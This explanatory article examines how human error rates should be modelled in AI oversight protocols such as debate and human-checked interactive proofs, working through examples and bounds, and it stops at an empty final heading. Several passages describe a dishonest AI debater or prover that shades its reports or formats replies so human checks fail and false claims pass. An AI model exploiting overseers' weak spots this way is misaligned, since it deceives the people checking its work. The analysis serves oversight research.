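# Which distribution should human errors be measured against in AI oversight protocols?

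## What is a human oracle, and why does its error rate need a distribution?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check in full. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe its central question as whether a limited overseer with far fewer resources can still evaluate and steer a more capable system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one method, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win. A debate follows a single line of argument and counterargument, rather than every possible one, until it reaches a point small enough for a person to settle.

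*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants a review of the studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. An AI system, Alice, searches the literature, drops studies with clear methodological flaws, keeps randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and runs the statistics. A second system, Bob, examines each step and may challenge one, such as Alice's decision to exclude a particular study. Alice has already had to state how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in that study, say three in four. Human raters then judge only whether the study has a clear flaw. If the share who say it does is close enough to three quarters, Alice wins the whole debate. Otherwise, Bob wins.

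A leaf question, such as "Does this study contain the flaw?", is a small question at the end of a decomposition that a person answers directly. The people who answer these questions are the human oracle, written H. The word oracle comes from complexity theory, where it means a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Since human time is expensive, a model trained to imitate people may take over the role.

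If cost were no object, one could expand the whole tree and consult H at every leaf. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this exhaustive computation M. They hypothesise that M would produce correct answers, and the purpose of debate is to reach the same answers without running it. The verifier is the trusted procedure that decides the outcome of the short debate, with only a few questions to H at its disposal. (Some authors use "verifier" for M itself, since M is the check that one would run if one could.)

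A good protocol is complete and sound. Completeness means that the verifier usually accepts a true claim when its defender is honest, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that the verifier rarely accepts a false claim when the opponent is honest, whatever the defender does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally require that, under these conditions, the verifier accept a true claim with probability at least c, for some c above one half, and a false claim with probability at most s, for some s below one half. For an oracle whose answers vary at random, they prove c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, provided that small changes in H do not affect M too much. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between c and s.

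In these definitions, a claim is "true" if M, consulting H, would output yes. A sound protocol can therefore still return a false conclusion about caffeine if the raters misjudged the studies. The theorem covers only the step from the short debate to M's output, and whether that output is correct about the world depends on how good H is.

### An assumption about errors

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sets out what one might assume about H. He models it as a function H: X→ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. For the caffeine study, H(x) might put probability 3/4 on "yes, there is a flaw" and 1/4 on "no". His candidate assumption, which he labels G, reads:

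H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions x drawn from μ.

Here the reference distribution μ is a probability distribution over questions, and the error bound ε is a number between 0 and 1. Because H can answer the same question differently on different occasions, a simple convention is to call H wrong on x when its more probable answer is wrong. G limits how many errors there are but does not specify which questions they occur on.

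Whether a given ε is small depends on how M uses the answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim decided by a majority vote over 99 published papers, with one leaf question per paper. If 50 papers support the claim, one wrong answer can overturn it. If 66 do, it takes 17. An error rate of about 1%, or one wrong answer in 99, can therefore reverse the result in the first case but not in the second.

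A reviewer's error rate depends on which cases she judges. Suppose she checks studies for flaws, and errs on 0.2% of plain cases and 40% of studies with a subtle statistical fault. If 2% of the studies she sees in an ordinary year are subtle, her error rate is 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.4, or about 1%, so she is 99% accurate. Now suppose two debaters pick the studies, and half of their disputes concern subtle cases, since plain cases leave little to dispute. Her error rate is then 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 20%, though her skill hasn't changed. If she sees only subtle cases, it is 40%. Saying that she is 99% accurate therefore puts no limit on how often she errs in a debate, unless we also know which studies that figure covers.

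A change of questions can also make a judge look more accurate. In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested a toy version of debate in which the judge, an image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, 74.4% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them, and 88.9% when the liar also had to commit in advance to one false digit. (The 74.4% is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge still chose among all ten digits.) OpenAI's summary of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), reports that the pattern of errors changed too. Mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern, while successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The same frozen classifier therefore had three accuracies, depending on who picked the pixels and under what rules. Researchers still have to choose between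 these regimes. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) used randomly drawn partial views of an image in its experiments, and lists as a limitation that no debating agents selected them.

Irving names two candidates for μ. The natural distribution is over the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution is over the questions they receive once the debaters have learned to play well.

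### Where errors count and where they fall

The distribution μ specifies which questions errors are counted over, but not why H errs on one question rather than another. Random error has the same probability on every question. Input-dependent error has a probability that varies with the question, because some questions are harder than others or play on a bias. With adversarial error, the analyst doesn't model the cause, but allows H an error budget of ε and assumes the errors fall wherever they hurt the protocol most. The analyst can assume this without believing that the raters are hostile.

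People confuse the two choices partly because debaters are adversaries too. A debater who steers towards hard questions changes which questions H receives, whereas an analyst who assumes adversarial error keeps the same questions and assumes the worst about which answers are wrong. A bank teller who checks banknotes for forgeries can illustrate all the combinations, with a sorting machine that stands for the protocol.

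| What places the error | Counted over all the notes of an ordinary day | Counted over the notes that a sorting machine sets aside for her |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (random error) | Her attention lapses on 1 note in 100, whatever the note. | She still lapses on 1 note in 100. |
| The question (input-dependent error) | She misjudges worn notes, but few of the day's notes are worn, so she is seldom wrong. | The machine sets aside mostly worn notes, so she is often wrong. |
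| An adversary with a budget (adversarial error) | She is wrong on at most 1 of the day's notes in 100, and the bank assumes that these include the largest forgeries. | She is wrong on at most 1 in 100 of the notes set aside, and the bank assumes that these are the largest forgeries among them. |

In the top row, the choice of μ makes no difference. A percentage given without a distribution may sound complete because people assume a constant error rate like this one. In the bottom row, the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose 10,000 notes pass through the bank in a day and the machine sets aside 80 of them. A 1% bound on errors over the day's notes allows 100 errors, so the teller could be wrong on all 80 and the bound would still hold.

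Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with open questions that concern the rows of this table. They asked whether debate could cope with an oracle that errs on an arbitrary subset of limited size, or with one that makes arbitrary errors on a randomly selected subset of questions. Both leave the column implicit. Measuring a subset by its size alone gives every possible question equal weight, including questions that nobody would ever ask.

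Real people will move between rows. In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley listed illness, fatigue, haste, stress and manipulation among the causes of human error. He pointed out that some of these produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce very directed ones.

### Errors that return

Under fresh noise, a rater who is asked the same question twice gives a second answer that is independent of the first. Holland and colleagues explicitly model the oracle's responses as independent even when a query is repeated. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer then reduces errors. If the rater errs one time in ten, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five about 0.9%. Repetition does not reduce a persistent error, because the rater gives the same wrong answer each time.

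The difference shows in the theory of sorting, where an algorithm has to put n items in order by comparing them in pairs. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) treats fresh noise, in which each comparison comes out wrong with a fixed probability below one half and the algorithm may repeat it. Repeating each comparison some multiple of log n times and taking the majority result is enough to sort correctly with high probability. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) treats the case in which a repeated comparison always returns the same result. Under any algorithm, some item then ends up, with high probability, at least on the order of log n places from where it belongs. These persistent errors still fall at random across the pairs, so persistence is a separate matter from the rows of the table.

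To try to get independent answers from people, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing the question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works to the extent that errors are independent across people or wordings. A majority vote won't correct a misconception that all the raters share. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by biases or emotional appeals.

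### Errors in opposite directions

A single ε also combines mistakes that have opposite consequences. False acceptances, where H upholds a false claim, weaken soundness, while false rejections, where H rejects a true claim, weaken completeness. If 99 claims in 100 are true, a rater who approves every claim without reading it is 99% accurate but accepts every false one. A bound on total error is therefore of little use to a safety analyst unless μ contains a fair share of false claims or each direction has its own bound. A "yes" also doesn't always mean acceptance. In the caffeine review, Alice claimed that the study *has* a flaw, so a rater who overlooks a real flaw commits a false rejection.

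### Wrong by what standard?

So far we have assumed that some answers are wrong. That assumption is safe for a step in a proof, but less safe for "a clear methodological flaw". Brown-Cohen and colleagues, discussing AI-drafted laws and contracts, define correctness by human judgement, which, read strictly, means that H cannot err. An error rate therefore requires a standard other than the answer the rater happened to give. That standard may be a fact, such as whether the study assigned its students at random, or the answer the same person would give with more time and better help.

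In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no source of ground truth. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which gives "some purchase on ε" if one also knows μ, and he called that part hard. His reply relies on the standard of more time and help, under which any mistake that the expert team shares with the hurried rater goes undetected, so the estimate of ε can be too low.

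When a model stands in for the person, two errors need bounds. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the systematic error of the human input relative to reality from the systematic error of the simulation relative to the human input. If people are wrong on at most 2% of questions and the model departs from them on at most 3%, the model is wrong on at most 5%. That sum is valid only when both percentages refer to the same distribution μ. A developer who tests people on everyday questions and the model on questions from debates can't add the two percentages to bound the model's error.

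## What can a protocol guarantee if human errors are random?

Random errors are the easiest kind to deal with if the noise is fresh, since repetition then removes them at a rate that one can calculate. Suppose a rater answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability p, where p is below one half. A verifier that collects k answers (k odd) and follows the majority goes wrong only if more than half of them are wrong. The expected share of wrong answers is p, so the actual share has to exceed its expectation by at least 1/2 − p. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent variables strays from its mean, then gives

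P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − p)²).

For p = 0.1 and k = 11, the bound is exp(−3.52), or about 0.03. The exact probability that six or more of the eleven answers are wrong is about 0.0003, a hundred times smaller. Though loose, the bound shows how the number of answers needed grows with p. By this bound, 23 answers are enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority below one in a thousand when p = 0.1, compared with 347 when p = 0.4 and 1,383 when p = 0.45. A rater who is only slightly better than chance is therefore still usable, but many more answers are needed.

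The proof needs independence at a single step. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(ΣXᵢ ≥ k/2) ≤ e^(−λk/2) · E[e^(λΣXᵢ)].

If the answers are independent, the expectation on the right factors into k expectations, each at most exp(λp + λ²/8), and setting λ = 4(1/2 − p) gives the bound. If they aren't independent, the expectation may not factor this way, and the exponential decrease in k can disappear.

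### The price of a whole computation

A protocol has to get many answers right. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) studies how many more questions an algorithm needs when answers are noisy, if it may repeat any question and its final output must be right with probability at least 1 − Q. As in sorting with fresh noise, the basic method is to repeat every question and take the majority answer. If the algorithm asks d questions, repeating each on the order of log(d/Q) times keeps the chance that a given majority is wrong below Q/d, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most Q.

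With 1,000 leaf questions and p = 0.1, a verifier that asks each question once gets about 100 wrong answers on average. If it asks each question 19 times and takes the majority answer, the chance that any of the majorities is wrong falls below 1%. For a million questions, 31 repeats keep that chance below 1%, so a computation a thousand times larger needs only 12 more repeats per question.

Some computations don't need even this logarithmic increase. Without noise, an algorithm has to read all N answers in the worst case to learn whether any of them is "yes", or whether the number of yeses is even. Feige and colleagues found that with noise, the second task takes more questions than the first. Checking whether any of N steps contains a flaw takes on the order of N log(1/Q) questions, which for a fixed Q is a constant number per step. Parity (odd or even) takes on the order of N log(N/Q).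 Deciding whether at least K of N answers are "yes" takes on the order of N log(m/Q), where m is the smaller of K and N − K. The majority vote over 99 papers has m = 49, so it takes nearly as many questions as parity.

A sports tournament shows how some problems can need fewer answers. To find the best of N teams when the better team sometimes loses, a tournament can have each pair play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. This takes fewer than 3N games, because most teams drop out before the series get long. Computing parity has no such shortcut, since every answer matters until the end.

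*A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) turns this contrast into a general theorem. The total influence I of a function is the number of single answers whose reversal would change the output, averaged over all possible inputs. Any algorithm that computes the function needs at least a constant times I log I noisy questions. For parity, I equals N, so the logarithmic factor is unavoidable. The theorem gives no useful lower bound for "is any answer yes?", because I is close to zero.

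Raters can vary in reliability. The algorithms of Feige and colleagues still work if an adversary sets the reliability of each answer separately, as long as it never drops below a fixed level above one half and the errors stay independent. The fixed level matters because, on a question that most raters get wrong, adding raters makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong.

In all of these results the vote count itself never fails. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, considered machines in which every part can fail, including the parts that take the vote. He treated error as "an essential part of the process under consideration" rather than as an accident. Suppose a component takes the majority of three inputs, each wrong independently with probability η, and itself inverts the result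 with probability ε. Its output is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1% and the inputs start out reasonably accurate, the error settles near 1.03%, however many layers of such components there are. If ε exceeds 1/6, each layer increases the error, which approaches 50%.

To apply this to a whole machine, von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of wires and inserted what he called a restoring organ, a small circuit that brings a mostly correct bundle closer to agreement. In the version that *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) describes, it takes a bundle in which less than a fraction 5ε of the wires are wrong and returns one in which less than 2ε are wrong. The redundancy needed is again logarithmic. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), a circuit of N gates grows by a factor on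 the order of log(N/δ), where δ is the failure probability the designer will accept. In an oversight protocol, software usually counts the votes, so p only has to stay below one half. Von Neumann's stricter threshold becomes relevant if people also combine the votes, for example when a supervisor decides which of three reviewers to believe.

### A debate about what people would say

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build their debate protocol on the same statistics, but they don't treat any single answer as an error. They model human judgement as a stochastic oracle O, which picks a person at random, asks them the question z, and records the answer. Each question therefore has a probability P[O(z) = 1] of a "yes", and the noise is drawn anew each time the question is asked. Holland and colleagues still used this model in September 2026.

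The computation M consults O over the course of T steps. A claim is true if M outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3, and false if that probability is below 1/3. The caffeine review showed a single dispute. The full protocol follows one run of M:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. When the step is a question to a person, this is the share of people who would say yes.
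2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two, drop any whole number from the sum, and set the bit to 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability. Neither can rig the bit alone.
3. Bob may stop the debate at any step he disputes. The verifier then puts that one question to people r = 192d² ln 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up, and rules against Alice if the observed share differs from hers by 1/(4d) or more.
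4. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides it.

The number K measures how sensitive M is. It has to appear because the verifier's poll can't detect a very small misstatement. A dishonest Alice could shade every one of T probabilities slightly in the same direction, and the effects might add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that M is K-Lipschitz at O, which means that for any other oracle O′,

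sup over x of |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

In words, if each answer's probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of M's output changes by less than K times that amount. The paper's example compares an average with an XOR, or parity. If M outputs the answer of a random member of a population, a shift of one percentage point in everyone's answer probabilities shifts the output probability by one point, so K is about 1. If M outputs the XOR of 100 answers, K is 100. When all the answers are certain to be "no", the probability that the XOR is 1 is 0, but it rises to 43% if each person instead says "yes" 1% of the time.

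K depends on the answers as well as on the rule. For the vote over 99 papers, suppose raters are unanimous about each paper. If 50 papers support the claim, K is 50, because the small chances of reversal on each of the 50 add up. If 66 support it, K is below 3.

Given this condition, the verifier needs a number of human answers proportional to K² and independent of T. The completeness figure of 3/5 comes from a short calculation. M says "yes" to a true claim with probability above 2/3. Misstatements too small to catch cost at most K/d, which is 1/150, and unlucky samples cost two factors of 49/50. The product (2/3 − 1/150)(49/50)² is about 0.63, just above 3/5. (Holland and colleagues, restating the result, give completeness as 2/3, but the proof they cite supports only 3/5.)

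The logarithmic factor from the noisy-query results now applies to the debaters' simulations. An honest debater has to estimate all T probabilities well, so she simulates human answers 192d² ln(100T) times at each step. The verifier polls people about only one step, and the number of answers it needs doesn't grow with T. This is the protocol's main advantage, and it relies on AI systems that can predict human answers accurately.

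The number of human answers is independent of T but still very large. With K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 20 million answers to a single question. A sharper statistical bound would reduce that number, but not enough to make the protocol practical. Even a simple random poll needs about 1.5 million answers to measure a share near three quarters to within 1/1200, as the proof requires, with 98% reliability. Nobody could run the protocol with these numbers, so the result is best read as a statement about how the required work scales. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem, with different constants, in the proof assistant Lean.

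A designer can lower K by writing redundancy into M. Suppose M needs the XOR of 100 facts and raters misreport each fact 10% of the time. If M uses one answer per fact, its output is practically a coin toss. If M takes the majority of eleven answers per fact, its output is wrong about 3% of the time and K falls below 5. The debaters simulate the extra answers as part of M, so no person has to give them. It is unknown whether this method also works for arguments in ordinary language. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem finding theorems that would turn unstable arguments into stable ones, as error correction does for circuits.

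### Noise around the human, and bias in the human

In doubly-efficient debate, the oracle's own probabilities define the right answer, so a debater can lose by contradicting the raters' mistakes. Suppose that three quarters of raters would say that a sound caffeine study has a clear flaw because they misunderstand its design. An honest Alice has to report 3/4. If she reports a low probability because she knows the study is sound, Bob can stop the debate, the verifier will poll the raters, and Alice will lose. Polling more raters won't help her, since a larger poll only measures the mistaken 3/4 more precisely. The theorem covers noise around H but does not correct bias in H.

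The Lipschitz condition gives some protection against slight bias. Let O′ be an ideal oracle that answers as people would if they understood everything relevant. If real people's probabilities are within two percentage points of the ideal on every question, and K is 3, then M's output probability is within six points of what it should be. But the condition depends on the largest gap over all questions. One question on which raters are badly misled makes that gap large and the guarantee vacuous, even if M rarely queries the oracle on it. The condition doesn't use a reference distribution μ, so a low average error rate doesn't help.

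Holland and colleagues propose a test that lets Bob challenge Alice when her reports are biased in one direction over many steps, even if no single report is far enough off to dispute. Averaging shrinks independent noise, so over a window of 100 steps the verifier can use a threshold ten times smaller than at a single step. Because the test compares Alice with O, it can detect a debater's bias relative to human opinion, but not a bias in human opinion itself.

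### Judges who err together

In its agenda, the UK AI Security Institute describes judges' biases as "highly correlated across time and across different judges". The agenda gives no figure for either correlation, so the next step is to work out how much correlation would spoil a panel vote.

Suppose each judge errs 10% of the time. Some of those errors are independent, while others have a common cause, such as a misconception from the same textbook, that makes all the judges err at once.

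| Judges on the panel | All errors independent | One error in ten shared | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 101 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The entries are the probability that the majority is wrong. If only one error in ten is shared, a panel of eleven is wrong about 34 times as often as the independent model predicts, and adding ninety more judges does not visibly lower the error rate. A small pilot study could miss this problem. With three judges, the error rates in the first two rows, 2.8% and 3.3%, are hard to tell apart, so a developer could find the independent model accurate in the pilot and then rely on it for a large panel. Disagreement among judges would not reveal a mistake they share either.

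The same loss appears in the variance of the panel's average. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, averaging k judges reduces the variance only as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the last column ρ is about 0.47, so eleven judges are equivalent to roughly two independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.2.

Hardware designers run into a similar limit. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a network in which several copies of each unit vote, so that one faulty copy can't spoil the result. Adding more copies of each unit "does not enlarge the tolerance to systematic errors".

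This objection only partly applies to doubly-efficient debate. If the verifier draws people at random from a large, fixed population, their answers to any given question are independent, even when most of that population shares a misconception. The misconception is reflected in the value of P[O(z) = 1], and the theorem still holds. The judges' errors appear correlated only across questions, because the judges all tend to fail on the same ones.

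A shared shift in opinion does more damage because it violates an assumption of the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, which applies only if the raters' judgments are drawn with the probability that the honest debater estimated. With K = 1, the verifier allows a difference of at most 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Suppose newspapers report a retracted caffeine trial on the morning of the poll, and every rater becomes two points more likely to see a flaw. Alice had correctly estimated 75%, but the poll now comes out near 77%, so she loses despite debating honestly. The same can happen without news if the developer recruits all the raters from one contractor, whose training has made them slightly stricter than the people Alice learned to predict.

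## What changes if errors depend on the question?

So far p has been a single error rate. Now let p(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater answers question x wrongly. The noise can still be fresh, but the probability of an error now varies by question.

Suppose that p(x) is 0.1 on 99% of questions and 0.9 on the other 1%. In the caffeine review, the 1% might be crossover trials, in which every student takes caffeine before one exam and a placebo before another. Such a trial needs no separate control group, but nine raters in ten wrongly report its absence as a flaw. A single rater then errs 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 10.8% of the time. A majority vote of eleven raters errs about 1.03% of the time, and no larger panel can get below 1%. A developer who measured 10.8% and assumed it applied to every question would expect a majority of eleven to err only 0.045% of the time, which is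 too low by a factor of 23.

Voting also concentrates the errors on crossover trials, which account for one in twelve of a single rater's errors but 97% of an eleven-rater panel's. A single rater has a one in ten chance of judging a crossover trial correctly, while the panel's chance is about 3 in 10,000.

As the panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions, weighted by μ, on which p(x) exceeds one half. This share can be close to twice the average error rate but not more, because each such question adds more than half its weight to the average. If raters err 51% of the time on 21% of questions and never on the rest, adding raters nearly doubles the error rate, from 10.7% for a single rater to 21% for a very large panel. Agreement among raters can't be used to identify the bad questions, because two raters disagree 18% of the time whether p(x) is 0.1 or 0.9.

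### Rare failures and bad inputs

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, separated these two kinds of failure in 2016, when he was considering AI systems built from many copies of a weaker agent. He called the task of making rare, random failures rarer *reliability amplification*. In his scheme, three copies each propose an action and then vote on the proposals. If each copy has a 1% chance of behaving badly, whatever the input, two or more will behave badly together only about 0.03% of the time. When only one copy is bad, the scheme works to the extent that the good copies can recognise good proposals. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, because a much more capable bad copy could sway the other two.

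*Security amplification* deals with inputs that reliably cause failure. All three copies tend to fail together on such an input, so the aim is to make bad inputs scarcer. Christiano preferred to measure scarcity by how difficult it is to find a bad input, rather than by the chance that a random input is bad, because nobody will encounter one that is practically impossible to find. This measure needs no reference distribution, but it does require an estimate of how well an opponent can search, which changes as AI systems improve.

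Christiano's candidate method, meta-execution, breaks up the input so that no copy of the agent ever reads all of it. An agent that fails whenever it reads a certain phrase might then never see the phrase intact. He later added that meta-execution is not enough on its own.

### What a model can learn from wrong answers

To train a model to stand in for people, a developer gives it questions and people's answers. Learning theorists have studied how much such a model can learn when some answers are wrong, under several assumptions about the errors.

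In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied the mildest kind of error, random classification noise, in which every answer flips with the same probability η, below one half. A candidate rule that is wrong on a share e of the questions then disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the answers. With η = 0.1, the correct rule disagrees with 10% of the answers, and a rule that is wrong on 5% of questions disagrees with 14%. Given enough data, the rule with the fewest disagreements is therefore the correct one. The number of examples required by Angluin and Laird's bound grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 for η = 0.1 and 100 for η = 0.45.

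Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the error rate may vary from question to question but never exceeds some η below one half, so people are right more often than wrong on every question. Compared with the correct rule, a rule that errs on a set of questions R disagrees with at least an extra (1 − 2η)μ(R) share of the answers, so the correct rule still has the fewest disagreements. Repeating questions also still works, and the algorithms of Feige and colleagues could tolerate raters of varying reliability under this condition. Computation becomes harder because some fast algorithms for the constant-rate case depend on the noise being uniform.

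The crossover trials break that condition. Agnostic learning assumes nothing about the noise, and it guarantees only that the learned rule predicts the answers almost as well as the best rule available to the learner. In the caffeine example, the correct rule disagrees with 10.8% of the answers, while a rule that copies the raters' misconception about crossover trials disagrees with only 10.0%. A learner that can represent both rules will choose the misconception, and more data will make that choice more certain. A learner restricted to simpler rules might be unable to express the exception and so answer correctly, but a developer can't rely on that. In general, if a share β of the answers is wrong and the correct rule is available, the learned rule may be wrong on up to about 2β of the questions, because it can disagree with the answers on about β of the questions, as the correct rule does,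 and the answers can be wrong on a different β. The same factor of two applied to a very large panel.

In Leslie Valiant's 1985 model of malicious noise, the adversary replaces a share η of the training examples with any questions and answers it chooses, so the examples no longer follow μ. Michael Kearns and Ming Li later proved that, for almost any class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) on every distribution of questions. With 1% of the examples corrupted, that bound is about 1.01%. This model is relevant if developers train the stand-in on disputes that debaters selected.

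### Random checks by a fallible reviewer

An AI system that argues for its own work can adapt what it writes to the person who checks it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove a guarantee for this situation, with a person carrying out the verifier's checks on a single AI prover. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on what people think of it, unlike in doubly-efficient debate, where people's answers define the truth.

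Their example is a conference schedule that, according to the prover, has no conflicts. Before the review, the organiser lists every requirement that the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the prover for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Two numbers describe a round:

- The false-pass bound q is the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that she executes correctly. If the list has J requirements and the schedule violates at least one, q = 1 − 1/J.
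- The execution bound c is the lowest probability with which she executes a check correctly. (It has nothing to do with the c that stood for completeness.)

A false claim fails the round with probability at least c(1 − q), even if every check that she botches ends in a pass. Its chance of passing is therefore at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ each time the claim passes a check. She accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. She rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds first.

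If the claim is false, each round multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero. The expected evidence after the round is therefore no larger than the evidence before it, which makes the evidence a nonnegative supermartingale. The risk stays within δ because, by Ville's inequality, such a process starting at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Similarly, a gambler without an edge has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning one pound into twenty. The bound holds even if the prover bases each reply on everything that has happened so far, and unlike the majority-vote bound, it doesn't require the rounds to be independent.

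Suppose the schedule has five requirements, so q = 0.8, and let c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Then q̄ is 0.82. Fifteen passes bring the evidence to 19.6, which is below the required 20, so the organiser needs 16. The protocol will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time. A true claim is certain to be accepted only if she executes all 16 checks correctly, and the probability of that is guaranteed only to be at least 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19. The table gives the same calculation for other values, with δ = 0.05 and a prover that always answers adequately.

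| Execution bound c | Passes needed if q = 0.8 | True claim accepted at least | Passes needed if q = 0.5 | True claim accepted at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 14 | 87% | 5 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 46% | 5 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 19% | 6 | 53% |

Human error reduces completeness far more than soundness here. When c falls from 1 to 0.9, two extra passes are enough to protect the organiser against false claims, but most of the guarantee for true claims disappears. That guarantee is pessimistic because it counts every botched check of a true claim as a failure. If half of the botched checks passed, she would accept a true claim with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%.

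Random draws are also inefficient with only five requirements. If the organiser checked each requirement twice, a false claim would pass with probability at most 0.1², or 1%, and a true one with probability at least 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Random draws are meant for lists that are too long to check in full, but each pass is weak evidence for such lists. For 100 requirements and c = 0.9, Zhang and colleagues calculate that she needs 332 passes, while in their example she has 20 rounds. She may also want to follow up on something suspicious in the prover's replies. Zhang and colleagues let her mix such questions with random draws at a rate fixed before each round, but only the random draws count towards q. If one question in five is random, she needs 1,663 passes.

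If three people carry out each check, the majority decides, and their errors are independent, c rises from 0.9 to 0.972. With five requirements, 14 passes are then enough, and the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim rises from 19% to 67%. This assumes that each person is right at least 90% of the time on the particular reply they are checking.

That assumption is the hardest part of the theorem to justify. The bound c has to hold after every history and for every reply the prover might give, including accurate replies laid out in a way that makes them hard to compare. Suppose a trial finds that organisers execute 99% of checks correctly when the prover lists session times plainly, but only 10% when it mixes several time zones. If one reply in ten in the trial mixes time zones, the average is 90%. A prover defending a bad schedule can mix time zones every time. Its chance of passing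 a round is then as high as 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, and its chance of passing all 16 is 72%, rather than the 5% the organiser expected. Zhang and colleagues therefore state that a success rate averaged over participants, rounds or tasks is not evidence for c. A fixed layout for replies, or a tool that puts the two records side by side, would limit the prover's ability to make checks harder.

They also model what c might depend on:

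c = f(e, ξ) · exp(−ℓ/r(ξ)).

Here e is the effort spent on the check, ξ is the reviewer's expertise and access to tools, and ℓ is the cognitive load, or how much she has to read and keep in mind. The functions f and r do not fall as expertise grows, and f does not fall as effort grows. The limit on the number of rounds accounts for fatigue. A longer review therefore makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, because it adds checks the claim could fail and leaves less effort for each one. In one numerical example, where c starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points each round, reviews of two to eleven checks meet the targets of at most 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections.

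The study uses this model to compare a reviewer who multiplies two 20 × 20 matrices in full with one who spends the same total effort on five smaller randomised checks of the product. The full multiplication is correct 93.8% of the time, so the bound on accepting a false product is 6.2%, which misses a 5% target. The five checks lower that bound to 3.3% and still accept a true product at least 91% of the time. But if the assumed load of the full multiplication is halved, it also meets the targets for both false and true products. The load values are assumptions, and the study doesn't provide the measurements needed to tell whether smaller checks help people in practice.

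The paper's simulations used AI models instead of people and left out the prescribed checks and the evidence threshold. They can't provide a value of c for people, but they do show how much a verifier's errors can depend on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the verifier, questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prover, about 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. It accepted 15% of the prover's false initial answers and 67% of the true ones without a change. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones. The difference between 32% and 25% could be chance, but on these questions the verifier no longer accepted true answers more often than false ones.

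### Avoiding the questions people get wrong

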